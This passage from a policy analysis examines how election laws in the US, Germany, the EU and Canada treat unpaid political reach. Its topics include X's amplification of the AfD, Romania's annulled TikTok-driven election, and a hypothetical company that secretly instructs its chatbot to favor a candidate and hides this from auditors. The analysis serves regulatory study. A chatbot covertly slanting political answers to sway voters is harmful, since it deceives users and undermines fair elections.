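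A ranking change leaves no financial record. Suppose a platform gives every post a score and shows users the highest-scoring posts first. An engineer doubles the score of every post that praises Jones. A post that scored 40 now scores 80 and moves above one that scored 70. Each user still sees the same number of posts, so the server bill stays the same. The example company pays about a cent for each chatbot conversation, while a ranking change can reach every user at no added cost.

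The change produces no invoice, and the company pays the engineer their usual salary. An auditor who read every bank statement could confirm that the company employs engineers and rents servers, but would find nothing about Jones.

### What evidence could expose a hidden change

The company's logs would be the best evidence of what it did. Software companies normally record who changed the code, when, and what the previous version was. Records of the chatbot's answers could also show how many users in Jones's state received the slanted version. But a log might describe the change only as "improve political answers", so investigators would still need the executives' messages. As Morosini and colleagues point out, companies treat such records as trade secrets and rarely let outsiders examine them.

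Published instructions are weaker evidence but much easier to obtain. The Times could connect Grok's answers to particular changes because it knew what the prompts said and when they had changed. But the published text may be incomplete, and a company can change a model's political slant through training without changing the prompt. Even a complete prompt may not explain what a chatbot does, as with Grok's searches for Musk's opinions.

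Publishing ranking code has similar limits. Twitter published its code in March 2023, which opened the system to public audits, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). But Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform can change its algorithm at any time, even during an experiment, without researchers knowing.

Outside audits can show that a product treats candidates differently and roughly when this began. Auditors could ask the example company's chatbot the same 100 questions every day, from accounts in Jones's state and in neighboring states. If the answers turned in her favor overnight in her state alone, the change would be unlikely to be an accident. The auditors would need to start before the change, to have a baseline, and to use the real app, since the Princeton researchers warn that programming interfaces omit the memory and instructions that shape what users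 see. Even a good audit is only indirect evidence of intent, because a burst of favorable local news could also shift the answers.

A whistleblower can reveal the motive. Just Security considered whistleblowers the best hope for accountability if X secretly helped a candidate. An employee who kept the order to favor Jones can prove far more than a former colleague who looks at the feed and suspects an override. Whistleblowers also take a considerable risk. A current X employee told Hays, "If you're ready to get fired, that's when you say no." At the example company, only the executives and one engineer may know about the order. If the executives gave it in person, the engineer's testimony could be the only evidence of why they wanted it.

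## Free reach in German and European Union law

On January 9, 2025, six weeks before a German federal election, Elon Musk hosted a live conversation on X with Alice Weidel, the lead candidate of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). He told listeners, "People need to get behind the AfD", as Paternoster reported in *Germany's far-right AfD chief pushes back on Nazi claims*. Three months later, the FEC dismissed the complaint about Musk's similar livestream with Donald Trump because X had used its own platform. German law has no such exemption for a platform's owner. In Germany, advertising for a party can count as a donation even if nobody bought the space and the advertiser never spoke to the party.

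### When advertising by outsiders is a donation

Until 2024, supporters could advertise for a German party on their own initiative without the value counting as a donation. Eschmann (2025), in *Bundestagswahlkampf 2025*, a paper for the transparency group LobbyControl, writes that people around the AfD used this gap extensively to hide who was paying. Parliament closed it in February 2024. The new procedure, which appears in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Elftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Parteiengesetzes* (2024), works like this:

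1. Anyone who plans to advertise for a party must first tell the party what the advertising will contain, how extensive it will be, what it is worth and who is financing it.
2. The party can order the advertiser to stop. It must do so if it could not lawfully accept the donation.
3. If the party learns of the advertising and does not object promptly, it has accepted a donation.
4. If the party cannot reasonably demand a stop, it must inform the president of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, and describe the matter in its annual accounts.

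An advertiser who fails to notify the party or ignores an order to stop can be fined up to €100,000. For companies, the reform refers to a general rule that raises the maximum tenfold, to €1 million.

The Act also determines how the advertising is valued. Under the version published by Germany's Justice Ministry, the Bundesministerium der Justiz, parties must value non-cash benefits at the price people usually pay for the same or comparable services, not at what the advertiser spent. A party must name anyone who gives it more than €10,000 in a year, and it must immediately report any single donation above €35,000, which the Bundestag then publishes.

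In the first big test, Gerhard Dingler, an Austrian, hired an agency to put up more than 6,000 large posters for the AfD before the 2025 election. He notified the party, which did not object, so the posters counted as a donation. It appears as €2,349,906.62 in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Veröffentlichung von Spenden, die im Einzelfall die Höhe von 35.000 Euro übersteigen* (2025).

Journalists then reported that the money had apparently come from Henning Conle, a property billionaire. German parties may not accept donations that someone is recognizably passing on for an unnamed person, so the AfD risked a penalty of about €7 million, three times the posters' value (Paternoster, 2025, *Germany's AfD at risk of millions in fines over alleged illegal donation*). The party transferred the €2.35 million to the Bundestag as a precaution. It demanded the money back after Austrian prosecutors dropped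 their investigation of Dingler. A Berlin court ruled against the AfD in May 2026, and the party has appealed (Ground News, *The AfD Moves to the Next Instance in the Dispute*).

The rule therefore put the posters on the public record, but not the alleged source of their funding. Transparency Deutschland's *Positionspapier Weiterleitungsspende* warns that advertisers can still hide where their money came from. But Dingler had bought something from an agency at a price the party could report, while Musk had made no such purchase.

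### Whether X gave the AfD a donation

LobbyControl argues that X probably did. According to Eschmann, advertising is a donation if it is objectively useful to the party, calls on people to vote for it, and is something a party could normally buy. Musk had openly urged people to support the AfD. The livestreams on X of his conversation with Weidel and of an AfD party congress drew about 100 million views in total. Weidel's account gained 170,000 followers on the day of the conversation and grew from 658,544 to 886,056 followers within a week.

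The third condition matters most for platforms. X earns its money by selling reach. Users can pay to promote a single post or subscribe to make their whole account more prominent. Eschmann proposes estimating the donation from what X would have charged for the reach, much as a court estimates damages for an unlicensed photograph from the usual license fee.

At an assumed price of €5 per thousand views, 100 million views would be worth €500,000. Many of those views must have come from outside Germany, and some people will have scrolled past within seconds. Even so, just 200,000 views would be worth €1,000, the limit for most donors from outside the EU.

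The ban on larger foreign donations exempts Germans, EU citizens, companies mostly owned by either group, and companies with headquarters in an EU country. Eschmann concludes that neither Musk nor X could lawfully have made a larger donation. X might respond that an Irish subsidiary runs its European service, but that argument would depend on whether the subsidiary or its American owner had supplied the reach, and on which of them counts as the headquarters.

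The best defense is that the conversation was political opinion. Under the 2024 reform, statements about a party or its candidates are not advertising if they stay within general political debate and "economically relevant" advertising is not their main element. The Act presumes this when the value is €500 or less. Musk and Weidel talked about nuclear power, immigration, Israel and Hitler, which sounds more like an interview than a commercial. Newspapers and television stations regularly interview candidates, and their space has a price too. If reach alone turned an opinion into a donation, a popular talk-show host's endorsement would also be a donation.

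Eschmann answers that Musk was more than an influencer with a large audience because he could also control how widely X distributed his posts. If X's ranking favored the conversation, the company was giving the AfD reach that it normally sells. This would separate X's help from Musk's opinion fairly clearly, but someone would have to show that the boost happened. Eschmann cites *Do Alice Weidel and the AfD benefit from Musk's attention on X?* (2025), a data analysis by the Berlin research institute HIIG, which found that AfD accounts gained reach on X, but not on other platforms, from December 20, 2024, when Musk first endorsed the party. This is weak evidence of a boost because Musk had more than 200 million followers on X, so his endorsement would have had most of its effect there even without a change to the ranking.

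The European Commission, the EU's executive, also described Musk's posts as protected expression. European Newsroom reported that two commissioners wrote this in reply to members of the European Parliament who had asked about the visibility of his posts. But they were writing about EU platform law and said their investigation of X would continue. They did not address whether X had made a donation under German law.

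Eschmann also describes the legal writer Simon Wannagaat's argument that if X broke EU law by boosting the conversation, the boost could not be part of general political debate, so the exception for opinions would not protect it. No German court appears to have ruled on this.

### An examination without a published result

The Bundestag's administration, which supervises party finance, began examining the conversation the next day, according to Espreso's *German Bundestag probes Elon Musk's conversation with AfD's Alice Weidel* (2025). The administration has not published an outcome.

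The Bundestag's administration is poorly equipped to reach a decision. Eschmann points out that it can neither seize documents nor compel anyone to answer questions, and that its head, the Bundestag's president, belongs to one of the parties it supervises. In the Dingler case it relied on evidence from Austrian money-laundering investigators. Here it would need X's data to establish whether the ranking had favored the conversation and to calculate what that was worth. Eunews (2025) reported that a German court had demanded immediate access to some of X's election data before the vote, but in July Eschmann wrote that X was still refusing to release data even to researchers.

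A finding against X would not necessarily have led to a penalty for the AfD. Eschmann writes that a party owes three times the value of a forbidden donation only if it knew about the algorithmic boost when it accepted it. LobbyControl had publicly warned before the conversation that it might be an illegal donation. That would make it harder for the AfD to claim it was unaware of the legal problem, but the party could still say that it knew nothing about X's ranking.

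### Romania's annulled election

Romania had a more extreme case of reach that did not appear in a campaign's accounts. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist running as an independent, won the first round of the presidential election on November 24, 2024, with about 23 percent of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared that he had spent nothing.

Ten days later, Romania's president released intelligence documents about the campaign. According to the domestic intelligence service, a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them had been created in 2016 but had done almost nothing until then. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 in a month to accounts that promoted Georgescu. Other promoters had recruited influencers to post videos with a set text and hashtags.

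Someone had evidently spent money, even if Georgescu had not, but it was less clear who. Journalists at the Romanian website Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was running its own candidate against Georgescu. The influencers had described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters had supplied Georgescu's name. The party admitted that it had paid a communications agency but said someone had hijacked its campaign.

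Russia's role is also disputed. The intelligence documents compared the methods with earlier Russian operations but contained little public proof that Russia had directed this one. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general blamed a Russian influence campaign when he announced charges against Georgescu, who denies wrongdoing. TikTok denied treating Georgescu's account differently from other candidates'. Nobody has established how many votes the videos changed.

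The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on December 2, but on December 6, two days before the runoff, it unanimously annulled the whole election. It gave two main grounds:

- *Manipulated votes and unequal chances.* Georgescu's supporters had used digital technology and artificial intelligence without transparency and in breach of electoral law. Much of their material lacked the labels that election advertising must carry, and the court found that he had received preferential treatment on social platforms as a result.
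- *Undeclared financing.* Georgescu had reported a budget of zero, which the judges found incompatible with the size of his campaign.

The judges treated exposure as an unfair advantage without calculating what it would have cost. Their approach was much broader than the FEC's and led to a much harsher remedy, because millions of people lost votes they had already cast. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election solely on classified intelligence and should set out the violations and evidence precisely. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

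A German court would be unlikely to do the same. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) examined private influence on elections in *Fragen zur unzulässigen Wahlbeeinflussung durch Private* (January 2025). Under the standard Germany's Constitutional Court set in 2001, private influence can invalidate an election if it involves coercion, or something similarly serious that rivals could not counter by campaigning or going to court. That case concerned a state election in which a party had used money from secret accounts.

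Romania is also an imperfect precedent for a platform that persuades its own users at almost no cost. If the intelligence documents are right, people paid for much of Georgescu's reach without reporting the spending. A spending-based rule could have exposed those payments if someone had enforced it.

### The EU's definition of political advertising

Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It covers the preparation, placement, promotion, publication or distribution of a message, "normally provided for remuneration or through in-house activities", or as part of a political advertising campaign. The message must also meet one of two conditions:

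- It comes from a party, candidate or other political actor, or someone distributes it on their behalf, and it is not purely private or purely commercial.
- It is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behavior or a legislative process.

The word "normally" means that a message can qualify even if nobody paid for that particular message. The phrase "in-house activities" extends the definition to messages that an organization produces with its own staff and equipment, where there is no seller to pay. Under the second condition the sponsor doesn't have to be a politician, so a company acting alone can produce political advertising. Google's homepage message against a Brazilian bill would probably have qualified in Europe, since it came from Google's own policy staff and concerned legislation.

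Authorities decide whether a message is designed to influence a vote by looking for a clear and substantial link between the message and the vote. They consider factors including the message's content, language, sponsor, timing, audience and objective. This test is more flexible than the American test for express advocacy. It would be easier to apply to a chatbot that praises a candidate for weeks but never says "vote", but companies would find the result harder to predict.

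The definition has two exclusions. The first covers political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, which presumably protects most of Musk's own posts but does not clearly protect a decision by X to promote them. The second covers opinions and other material under editorial responsibility, such as a newspaper's endorsement, unless a third party specifically pays for them.

Each political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, specifies the election or law concerned, and discloses any targeting. It must also link to a longer notice that gives the dates, the amounts paid and the value of other benefits, whether the money came from inside or outside the EU, and, where technically feasible, how many people viewed the advertisement or interacted with it. The view count would matter most for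 a message that cost almost nothing. The publisher must keep the notice for seven years, and large platforms must add the political advertisements they publish to a public database. Penalties for violations can reach 6 percent of annual turnover.

In the three months before an election, the regulation also bars providers from selling political advertising services to sponsors controlled from outside the EU. Online advertisers may target people using personal data only if those people supplied it themselves and explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as their political opinions.

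### Why Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the regulation took full effect, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Google complained that the definition of political advertising was too broad for the company to reliably identify every ad on a political issue, and that it lacked dependable data on local elections across the EU. Meta called the requirements unworkable, particularly the limits on targeting.

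Their complaints have some merit. An advertisement for an electric car may count as political if it also praises a pending tax credit, and a platform would have to classify millions of such advertisements in more than 20 languages. But political advertising in Europe was a tiny part of both companies' revenue, so leaving was an easy way to avoid the cost of compliance.

Politicians can still post on these platforms for free, but they can no longer pay to reach people who do not follow them. The number of voters they reach therefore depends more on how the platform ranks their posts. This reach is also harder to value, because a company that sells no political advertising has no price for such advertising. A German regulator could use the price of commercial advertising instead, since the Political Parties Act allows comparisons with similar services.

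### Duties that do not depend on payment

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to the services with the largest audiences. If a platform or search engine has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, the Commission can designate it as "very large". Its owner must then assess, at least once a year, how its design and use could harm elections and public debate. The assessment must cover the ranking system and any other relevant algorithms. The owner must also take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

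The company must hire an independent auditor and publish the main results. The Commission can demand internal documents, ask for an explanation of an algorithm and inspect the company's premises. Unlike the FEC, it does not first have to find grounds to suspect a violation.

The Commission used these powers in both of this section's cases. In December 2024, it opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks in Romania. Eschmann reports that in January 2025 the Commission extended its investigation of X to examine whether X ranked some accounts preferentially, and demanded internal data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data, but that decision did not cover the ranking.

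These investigations are slow. Germans voted five weeks after the Commission extended the X investigation. Eschmann acknowledges that neither this law nor German donation law can prevent interference in an election that is under way, and knows of no convincing solution. Eschmann thinks that letting officials block a platform's political content in advance would disproportionately harm the separation of powers and democratic freedoms.

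The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates systems according to their purpose. Its list of high-risk systems includes those "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or how people vote. The list excludes tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software that plans a campaign's canvassing routes. A provider of a high-risk system must document how it works, manage its risks, design it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and register it in an EU database.

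The EU postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Until then, a company can run a chatbot expressly to influence an election without following the high-risk rules.

### The example company in Germany

Suppose the example company also has 50 million users in the EU. Before a German federal election, it gives its chatbot the same kind of instruction as in the Senate race, now to favor one party in answers to German users. It again has no contact with the party.

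Under German donation law, the lack of contact is no defense. The chatbot does not have to say "vote for" the party either. The Act contains no wording that requires a call to vote, although Eschmann treats one as a condition. The Act also covers advertising that does not name the party if the overall impression is clear. The main uncertainty is again the price. The table uses two figures from the earlier cost estimates and, for simplicity, treats a dollar as equal to a euro.

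| German threshold | Conversations at 1 cent, the company's cost | Conversations at €3.68, what a campaign would pay |
|---|---|---|
| €500: above this, the law no longer presumes an opinion | 50,000 | About 140 |
| €1,000: limit for most donors from outside the EU | 100,000 | About 270 |
| €35,000: immediate publication | 3.5 million | About 9,500 |

The Act's reference to usual prices favors the right-hand column. The company could again reply that political recommendations have no usual price, or that each conversation is a separate opinion worth less than four euros. The second reply seems weak because every conversation would result from the same instruction.

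If the instruction counts as advertising, the company must notify the party before using it. The party would then have to demand that the company stop, because an American company with American owners may not donate more than €1,000. The German rule therefore works as a ban for this company. A rival headquartered in Paris could legally give the same help, but the party would have to declare it.

A company that wanted to keep its instruction secret would not notify anyone. The party could not refuse help it knew nothing about, and the Bundestag's administration could not search the company's records. If the instruction leaked, the company would face a fine of at most €1 million, a modest sum for a large AI company.

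Regulation 2024/900 also seems to cover the chatbot's answers, because the company prepared them in-house to influence an election. But the duty to label an advertisement falls on its "publisher", which the regulation defines as a provider of political advertising services. The company could argue that it provides no service to anyone when it advances its own views. The text is unclear on this point, but a court might well reject that reading because it would leave the reference to in-house activities with little effect.

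If the company is a publisher, it must label the chatbot's political answers and name itself as the sponsor, so the campaign would no longer be hidden. It could not easily claim editorial responsibility instead, because AI companies usually warn users that a chatbot's answers may be wrong and do not represent the company's views, which is roughly the opposite of what a newspaper editor does. If the engineer told the chatbot to adapt its arguments to each user's politics, that could also violate the ban on profiling.

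With 50 million EU users, the company is large enough for the strictest part of the Digital Services Act, but the Commission would first have to designate its chatbot as a very large platform or search engine. A chatbot that searches the web resembles a search engine, but one that answers only from its training fits neither category well. If the Commission designated it, the company would have to assess how the chatbot's answers could affect elections, and an auditor would check the assessment. An honest assessment would mention the instruction. If the company concealed it and the Commission found out, the company could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

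From December 2027, whether the AI Act's rules on influencing voters cover the chatbot will depend on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider specifies in instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The executives intend the chatbot to influence voters, but the example company would describe it in all of these as a general assistant. Regulators could argue that the engineer's instruction belongs in the technical documentation and reveals the real purpose, but they would have to find it first. A company that openly sold a "campaign persuasion bot" could not claim that its product was a general assistant.

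## Canada's placement-cost test and a proposal for chatbots

Canadian law regulates more kinds of campaigning than American law, but its rules on naming a message's sponsor still depend heavily on payment. During a federal campaign, and in the pre-election period before a scheduled one, advertising for or against a party must carry a *tagline*, a disclaimer naming whoever authorized it. Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, treats an online message as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a *placement cost*, which is a charge for advertising space or for access to an audience.

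### What counts as a placement

In Canada, an online message counts as advertising only if it has a placement cost. A banner that a party buys on a news site has one. So does a banner that the site runs for free, according to the legal news site Mondaq, because Elections Canada uses the price the site typically charges. A payment to an influencer can also count as a placement cost. Emails, texts, free social media posts and anything on the speaker's own website are not advertising. The law professor Michael Pal told a parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that television and radio messages do not have to meet this test. He also warned against restricting people's ability to share information organically.

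Suppose a party pays a technology company $60,000 to set up a persuasive chatbot and $20,000 to run it during the campaign. If the party puts the chatbot on its own website, voters see no tagline, but the $80,000 can still count toward the party's spending limit. Elections Canada's handbook, which Lin quotes, requires campaigns to report what they spend on online communications "regardless of whether or not they are election advertising".

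The chatbot would not appear in an advertising registry either. The *Canada Elections Act* (2000) requires English-language platforms that sell advertising space and get at least 3 million visits a month from Canada to publish a copy of each political advertisement they carry and the name of whoever authorized it, as the law firm Blakes (2019) explains. A chatbot company that earns all its money from subscriptions would not have to keep a registry, however many Canadians used its product. The registries also capture only messages placed through a platform's own advertising system, so a party can pay an influencer directly without creating an entry, according to *Canada's Election Laws Aren't Ready for Social Media Influencers* by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy.

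### Third parties and foreign owners

Suppose the example company also has millions of Canadian users, and before a federal election it tells its chatbot to favor one party, without having any contact with that party. Canadian law would treat the company as a *third party*. Imagine Canada, an umbrella group for charities, describes a third party as a person, corporation or group that wants to influence an election without being a party or candidate.

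The law regulates third parties' advertising, their election surveys and their *partisan activities*, which are other activities that promote or oppose a party or candidate. Elections Canada's examples include canvassing and calling voters, according to Mondaq. A partisan activity does not need a placement cost or an explicit call to vote, so a chatbot that praised the party for weeks could qualify. If the chatbot argued only against a tax on AI companies, the placement-cost test would probably matter again, because taking a position on an issue is regulated as advertising, not as a partisan activity.

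Spending still determines when a third party must register. According to the text of section 353 in *CANADA*, a page on the website of Mexico's electoral tribunal, a third party must register once its expenses on these activities in an election period reach $500. Ignoring the exchange rate, the company would reach $500 after 50,000 conversations at one cent each, or after 136 at the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid to recruit and talk with one person.

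The Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), which passed as Bill C-25 in June, now generally requires registered third parties to fund their spending only with contributions from Canadian citizens and permanent residents. But a third party that got no more than 10 percent of its previous year's revenue from contributions may use its own money and "property or services that it has provided". The example company gets its revenue from subscriptions, so it would qualify. The wording also confirms that a company's use of its own services can count as an expense, which helps regulators.

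In return, the company would have to file a statement of its revenue and expenses for the year. An advocacy group that depends on donations has to name every individual who gave more than $200 toward its campaign. Duff Conacher of Democracy Watch told The Maple, a Canadian news site, that the exception would let wealthy interests influence elections with "dark money".

The new Act also tightened the rules on foreign influence. A company formed abroad counts as foreign if it does not carry on business in Canada, or if influencing voters is one of its primary activities there. The example company probably avoids both conditions, even though its owners are American, because it sells subscriptions to Canadians and nearly all of its conversations with them are unrelated to elections. It benefits from its size here much as it does under the FEC's major-purpose test. A small American group that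 offered Canadians only a political chatbot would count as foreign.

A foreign entity may not knowingly incur "any expense" to directly promote or oppose a party, so even a chatbot conversation that cost one cent could break the rule. The Act exempts an entity that only states an opinion or encourages people to vote a certain way, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's answers would qualify. The exemption for news and commentary applies regardless of expense, but the exemption for statements does not mention expense, so a foreign company that spent money on its chatbot's answers might lose the protection. Foreign entities also cannot give services to a third party's campaign, which would stop a foreign company from lending its chatbot to a Canadian advocacy group.

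Enforcement would be easier than in the United States or Germany. The Commissioner of Canada Elections can now summon witnesses and demand documents when investigating a possible violation, such as a failure to register, so the Commissioner could ask the example company for its engineer's instruction before anyone leaked it. But the administrative penalty for failing to register would be at most $100,000 for the company and $25,000 for each executive who authorized the violation.

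### The Mila proposals

Lin, who led the chatbot experiment during Canada's 2025 election, wrote *Governing AI Persuasion* as a policy fellow at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The brief argues that Elections Canada could regulate much of this persuasion by reinterpreting existing rules, leaving Parliament only a few gaps to fill. The table shows how its main measures would apply to the party that rents a chatbot and to the example company, which owns one and isn't acting as anyone's agent.

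| Measure | Requires | Party that rents a chatbot | Example company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat persuasive chatbots as partisan activity | Guidance | Applies | Applies, but registration starts at $500 |
| Treat paid distribution as placement | Guidance | Applies if it pays someone to carry the chatbot | Does not apply |
| Itemize development, computing and operating costs | Guidance | Applies | Applies only if it must register |
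| Count the value of a system built earlier | Guidance | Applies | Applies only if it must register |
| Show a notice of AI use and sponsor in regulated periods | Legislation | Applies | Depends on who counts as a sponsor |
| Keep written instructions for inspection | Legislation | Applies | Depends on who counts as a sponsor |
| Show the notice all year | Legislation | Applies | Applies without any payment |

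Lin compares a persuasive chatbot to a canvasser because both respond to the individual voter. Classifying the chatbot's use as a partisan activity would change little for the party, which already has to report what it spends. It would matter more for the example company, which could no longer easily argue that its chatbot's private conversations are not campaigning. The company would still not need a tagline, because only advertising requires one.

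The proposal on paid distribution covers payments to other websites that host the chatbot, platforms that promote it, and intermediaries that supply users for a fee per conversation. If the party paid a news site $5,000 to carry its chatbot, the chatbot would need a tagline there but not on the party's own site. The example company pays nobody to reach its users, so this proposal would not cover it.

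If the company sold advertising in its chatbot's answers, however, that space would have a typical price, and the company's own political messages there "would normally have" a placement cost. But Elections Canada also excludes content on a third party's own website, and it is unclear which rule would prevail.

Itemizing costs would make campaigns easier to compare. The party might currently report its $80,000 as a single website expense, but under Lin's proposal, Elections Canada would encourage it to list development, service fees, computing and human oversight separately. The example company's report would be less informative, since its low costs would give little idea of how many people its chatbot had reached.

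Lin also wants to stop campaigns from building a system early and then using it without counting its cost. Elections Canada could count either the system's development cost or the commercial value of an equivalent one. These amounts could differ greatly as AI gets cheaper. If a party spends $300,000 on a chatbot and uses it four years later, when it could rent a similar one for $20,000, counting the development cost would use up 15 times as much of its spending limit as counting the rental price. Counting the full cost of the example company's general-purpose model would be absurd, so the price of a comparable political chatbot would be a better measure.

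The notice would stay on screen throughout a conversation and tell users that they were talking to an AI system and who was behind it. During regulated periods, Lin would have it name the "sponsoring political entity", a term that fits a party but not clearly a software company. The year-round proposal refers only to a "sponsoring entity" and covers any chatbot deployed for partisan persuasion, so it more clearly applies to the example company. Neither version depends on payment. But the company would insist that its chatbot was a general assistant, and someone would have to prove otherwise.

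The written instructions could provide that proof. Lin notes that a public registry cannot easily hold a chatbot's answers, because each user gets different ones. Sponsors would instead keep a description of what the chatbot may promote or oppose, which claims it must avoid, and when it should hand a conversation to a person. Elections Canada or the Commissioner could request this description. A party could comply easily, but a company hiding its campaign would be unlikely to write an honest description. Requiring sponsors to keep the actual instructions, with the date of each change, would be harder to evade.

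Lin also suggests a law that would presume a chatbot to be partisan if a party, a candidate or a "regulated third party" deploys it, with exceptions for news organizations, private individuals and academic researchers. The presumption works for a chatbot built for a campaign. But it could fail to cover the example company's chatbot if the company had not yet spent $500, or cover every conversation about homework once it had.

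Lin points out that Canadian courts have upheld spending limits to keep elections fair. But in the *Working Families* case in 2025, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Ontario's limits on third-party spending before elections, although Mondaq notes that the decision does not directly affect the federal Act. A notice would not limit anyone's spending, so it may be easier to defend constitutionally than a lower spending limit.

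### Is computing a placement cost?

Lin briefly suggests that the computing cost of each conversation is analogous to a placement cost, because a sponsor pays for every conversation much as an advertiser pays for every placement. If Elections Canada adopted this view, the example company would be running advertisements even though it pays nobody to carry them.

The placement-cost test, as Lin describes it, has no minimum, so a conversation that costs one cent could count as advertising, and the company would have to identify itself from the first conversation. But one cent greatly understates what the help is worth, and a million conversations would count as only $10,000 of spending. The test would work much better for requiring taglines than for enforcing spending limits.

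The analogy is weak because a placement cost buys an audience, while computing produces the message and is more like the cost of printing a leaflet. Hosting a website also costs a little more with each visitor, yet Elections Canada does not treat a speaker's own website as advertising. If computing counted as a placement cost, it would be hard to explain why hosting did not, and if hosting counted too, many bloggers might need taglines. Lin concedes elsewhere in the brief that a chatbot on its sponsor's own website will generally not be advertising unless someone pays to place it.

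Sponsors might also stop paying for computing. They could publish a free political chatbot that runs on the user's computer, and the user would pay for the electricity.

### The Chief Electoral Officer's recommendations and new bills

In 2024, Canada's Chief Electoral Officer recommended that election content made or altered by AI carry a clear marker during regulated periods, whether or not anyone paid to distribute it. The Canadian Press' *Chief electoral officer proposes legislative changes to crack down on deepfakes* (2024) reported that the transparency proposals went beyond the bill then before Parliament and would need new legislation.

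Bill C-25 did not adopt the marker. Nichols (2026), in *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures*, reported that the bill did ban deceptive imitations of candidates, party leaders and election officials, with a defense for parody and satire. It also prohibited knowingly making false statements about how, when or where to vote in order to affect an election. The example company's chatbot would break neither rule if it argued for a party in its own voice and gave the correct voting date.

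On November 3, Canada's Chief Electoral Officer repeated the labeling recommendation and told MPs that it appeared to fall within Bill C-34, an online safety bill introduced in June (Elections Canada, *Remarks of the Chief Electoral Officer*, 2026). The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce harmful content and have procedures for users in crisis, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026), law professor Geist argued that the bill's labeling duty does not fully solve the problem of identifying misleading synthetic content.

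The example company's users need to know that its owner has chosen a party. They would learn almost nothing from an AI label, because they already know they are talking to a chatbot. The same is true of the European rule described in Global News' *Europe’s new AI transparency rules are in effect. Should Canada copy them?* (2026), which since August 2026 has required AI systems to notify users that they are not dealing with a human.

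Another of the Chief Electoral Officer's recommendations comes closer to requiring that. Parties, candidates and third parties would have to identify themselves as the source of all their electoral communications. The officer called the current rule, which covers only advertising, "much too narrow". Under this change, the placement-cost test would no longer affect which messages need taglines, but Parliament would still need to specify that a chatbot's slanted answers are its owner's communications. The officer discussed chatbots mainly as sources of information, and wanted them to direct voters to official sources on how to vote. Parliament could also consider requiring chatbots to cite party platforms when users ask about policies.

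Better sources might have helped in Quebec's October 2026 election. McGill University researchers estimated that 40 percent of voters had asked chatbots for election information, according to The Canadian Press' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (2026). Most Quebec news outlets had blocked chatbots from using their articles. In the last three weeks of the campaign, 39 percent of ChatGPT's voting advice came from an error-filled hobby website built with AI. Taylor Owen, one of the researchers, said nobody had intended this. A sponsor notice would not have helped, because there was no sponsor.

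A separate federal effort could lead to a year-round notice. In July, the government asked for comments on regulating deepfakes, chatbots and AI agents, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026). The consultation closed in September. In *Advancing AI transparency*, the Canadian Bar Association opposed labeling every use of AI and recommended rules proportionate to the risk. A notice limited to partisan persuasion would fit that approach.

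Lin's proposals for new guidance could move faster. On November 26, the Chief Electoral Officer said that Elections Canada was updating its political financing handbooks for Bill C-25 and planned to explain the new rules to third parties that had registered for the last general election (*Remarks of the Chief Electoral Officer*, 2026). The officer did not mention adding chatbots to the handbooks. The example company would not be included in that outreach unless it had registered for that election.

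## American court rulings on disclosure when little or nothing is spent

If an American legislature required the example company to identify itself, the company could challenge the law on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Courts have upheld most disclosure duties for people who spend substantial sums on campaigns, but they have sometimes rejected the same duties for people who spent almost nothing, partly because the paperwork was too much for such small efforts. No court appears to have ruled on a speaker that spends very little but reaches millions.

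### Exacting scrutiny

When a law limits what people may spend on their own political speech, the government has to show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. This test is called *strict scrutiny*, and few laws pass it. The Supreme Court applies a more lenient test, *exacting scrutiny*, to campaign disclosure laws, because people who have to disclose can still say what they want. Under this test, a disclosure law must have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest.

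In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the challengers objected to the federal thresholds, which required campaigns to record contributions above $10 and disclose those above $100. The Court suspected that Congress had not thought carefully about these amounts, but upheld them because they were not "wholly without rationality". It did not decide whether the government could publish contributions between $10 and $100.

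*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) struck down the ban on independent campaign spending by corporations. But eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure rules for advertisements promoting a film that attacked Hillary Clinton, even though the advertisements did not urge anyone to vote against her. Congress could therefore probably require disclosure from a chatbot's owner even if the chatbot praised a candidate without urging anyone to vote for them.

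The Court made the test somewhat stricter in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give the state confidential lists of major donors, but the state rarely used the lists to detect fraud. The Court struck down the requirement and held that a disclosure law must also be narrowly tailored to its purpose, though it need not be the least restrictive option. Roll Call's *Supreme Court wipes out California nonprofit donor disclosure law* (2021) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's warning in dissent that the decision marked disclosure requirements "with a bull's-eye".

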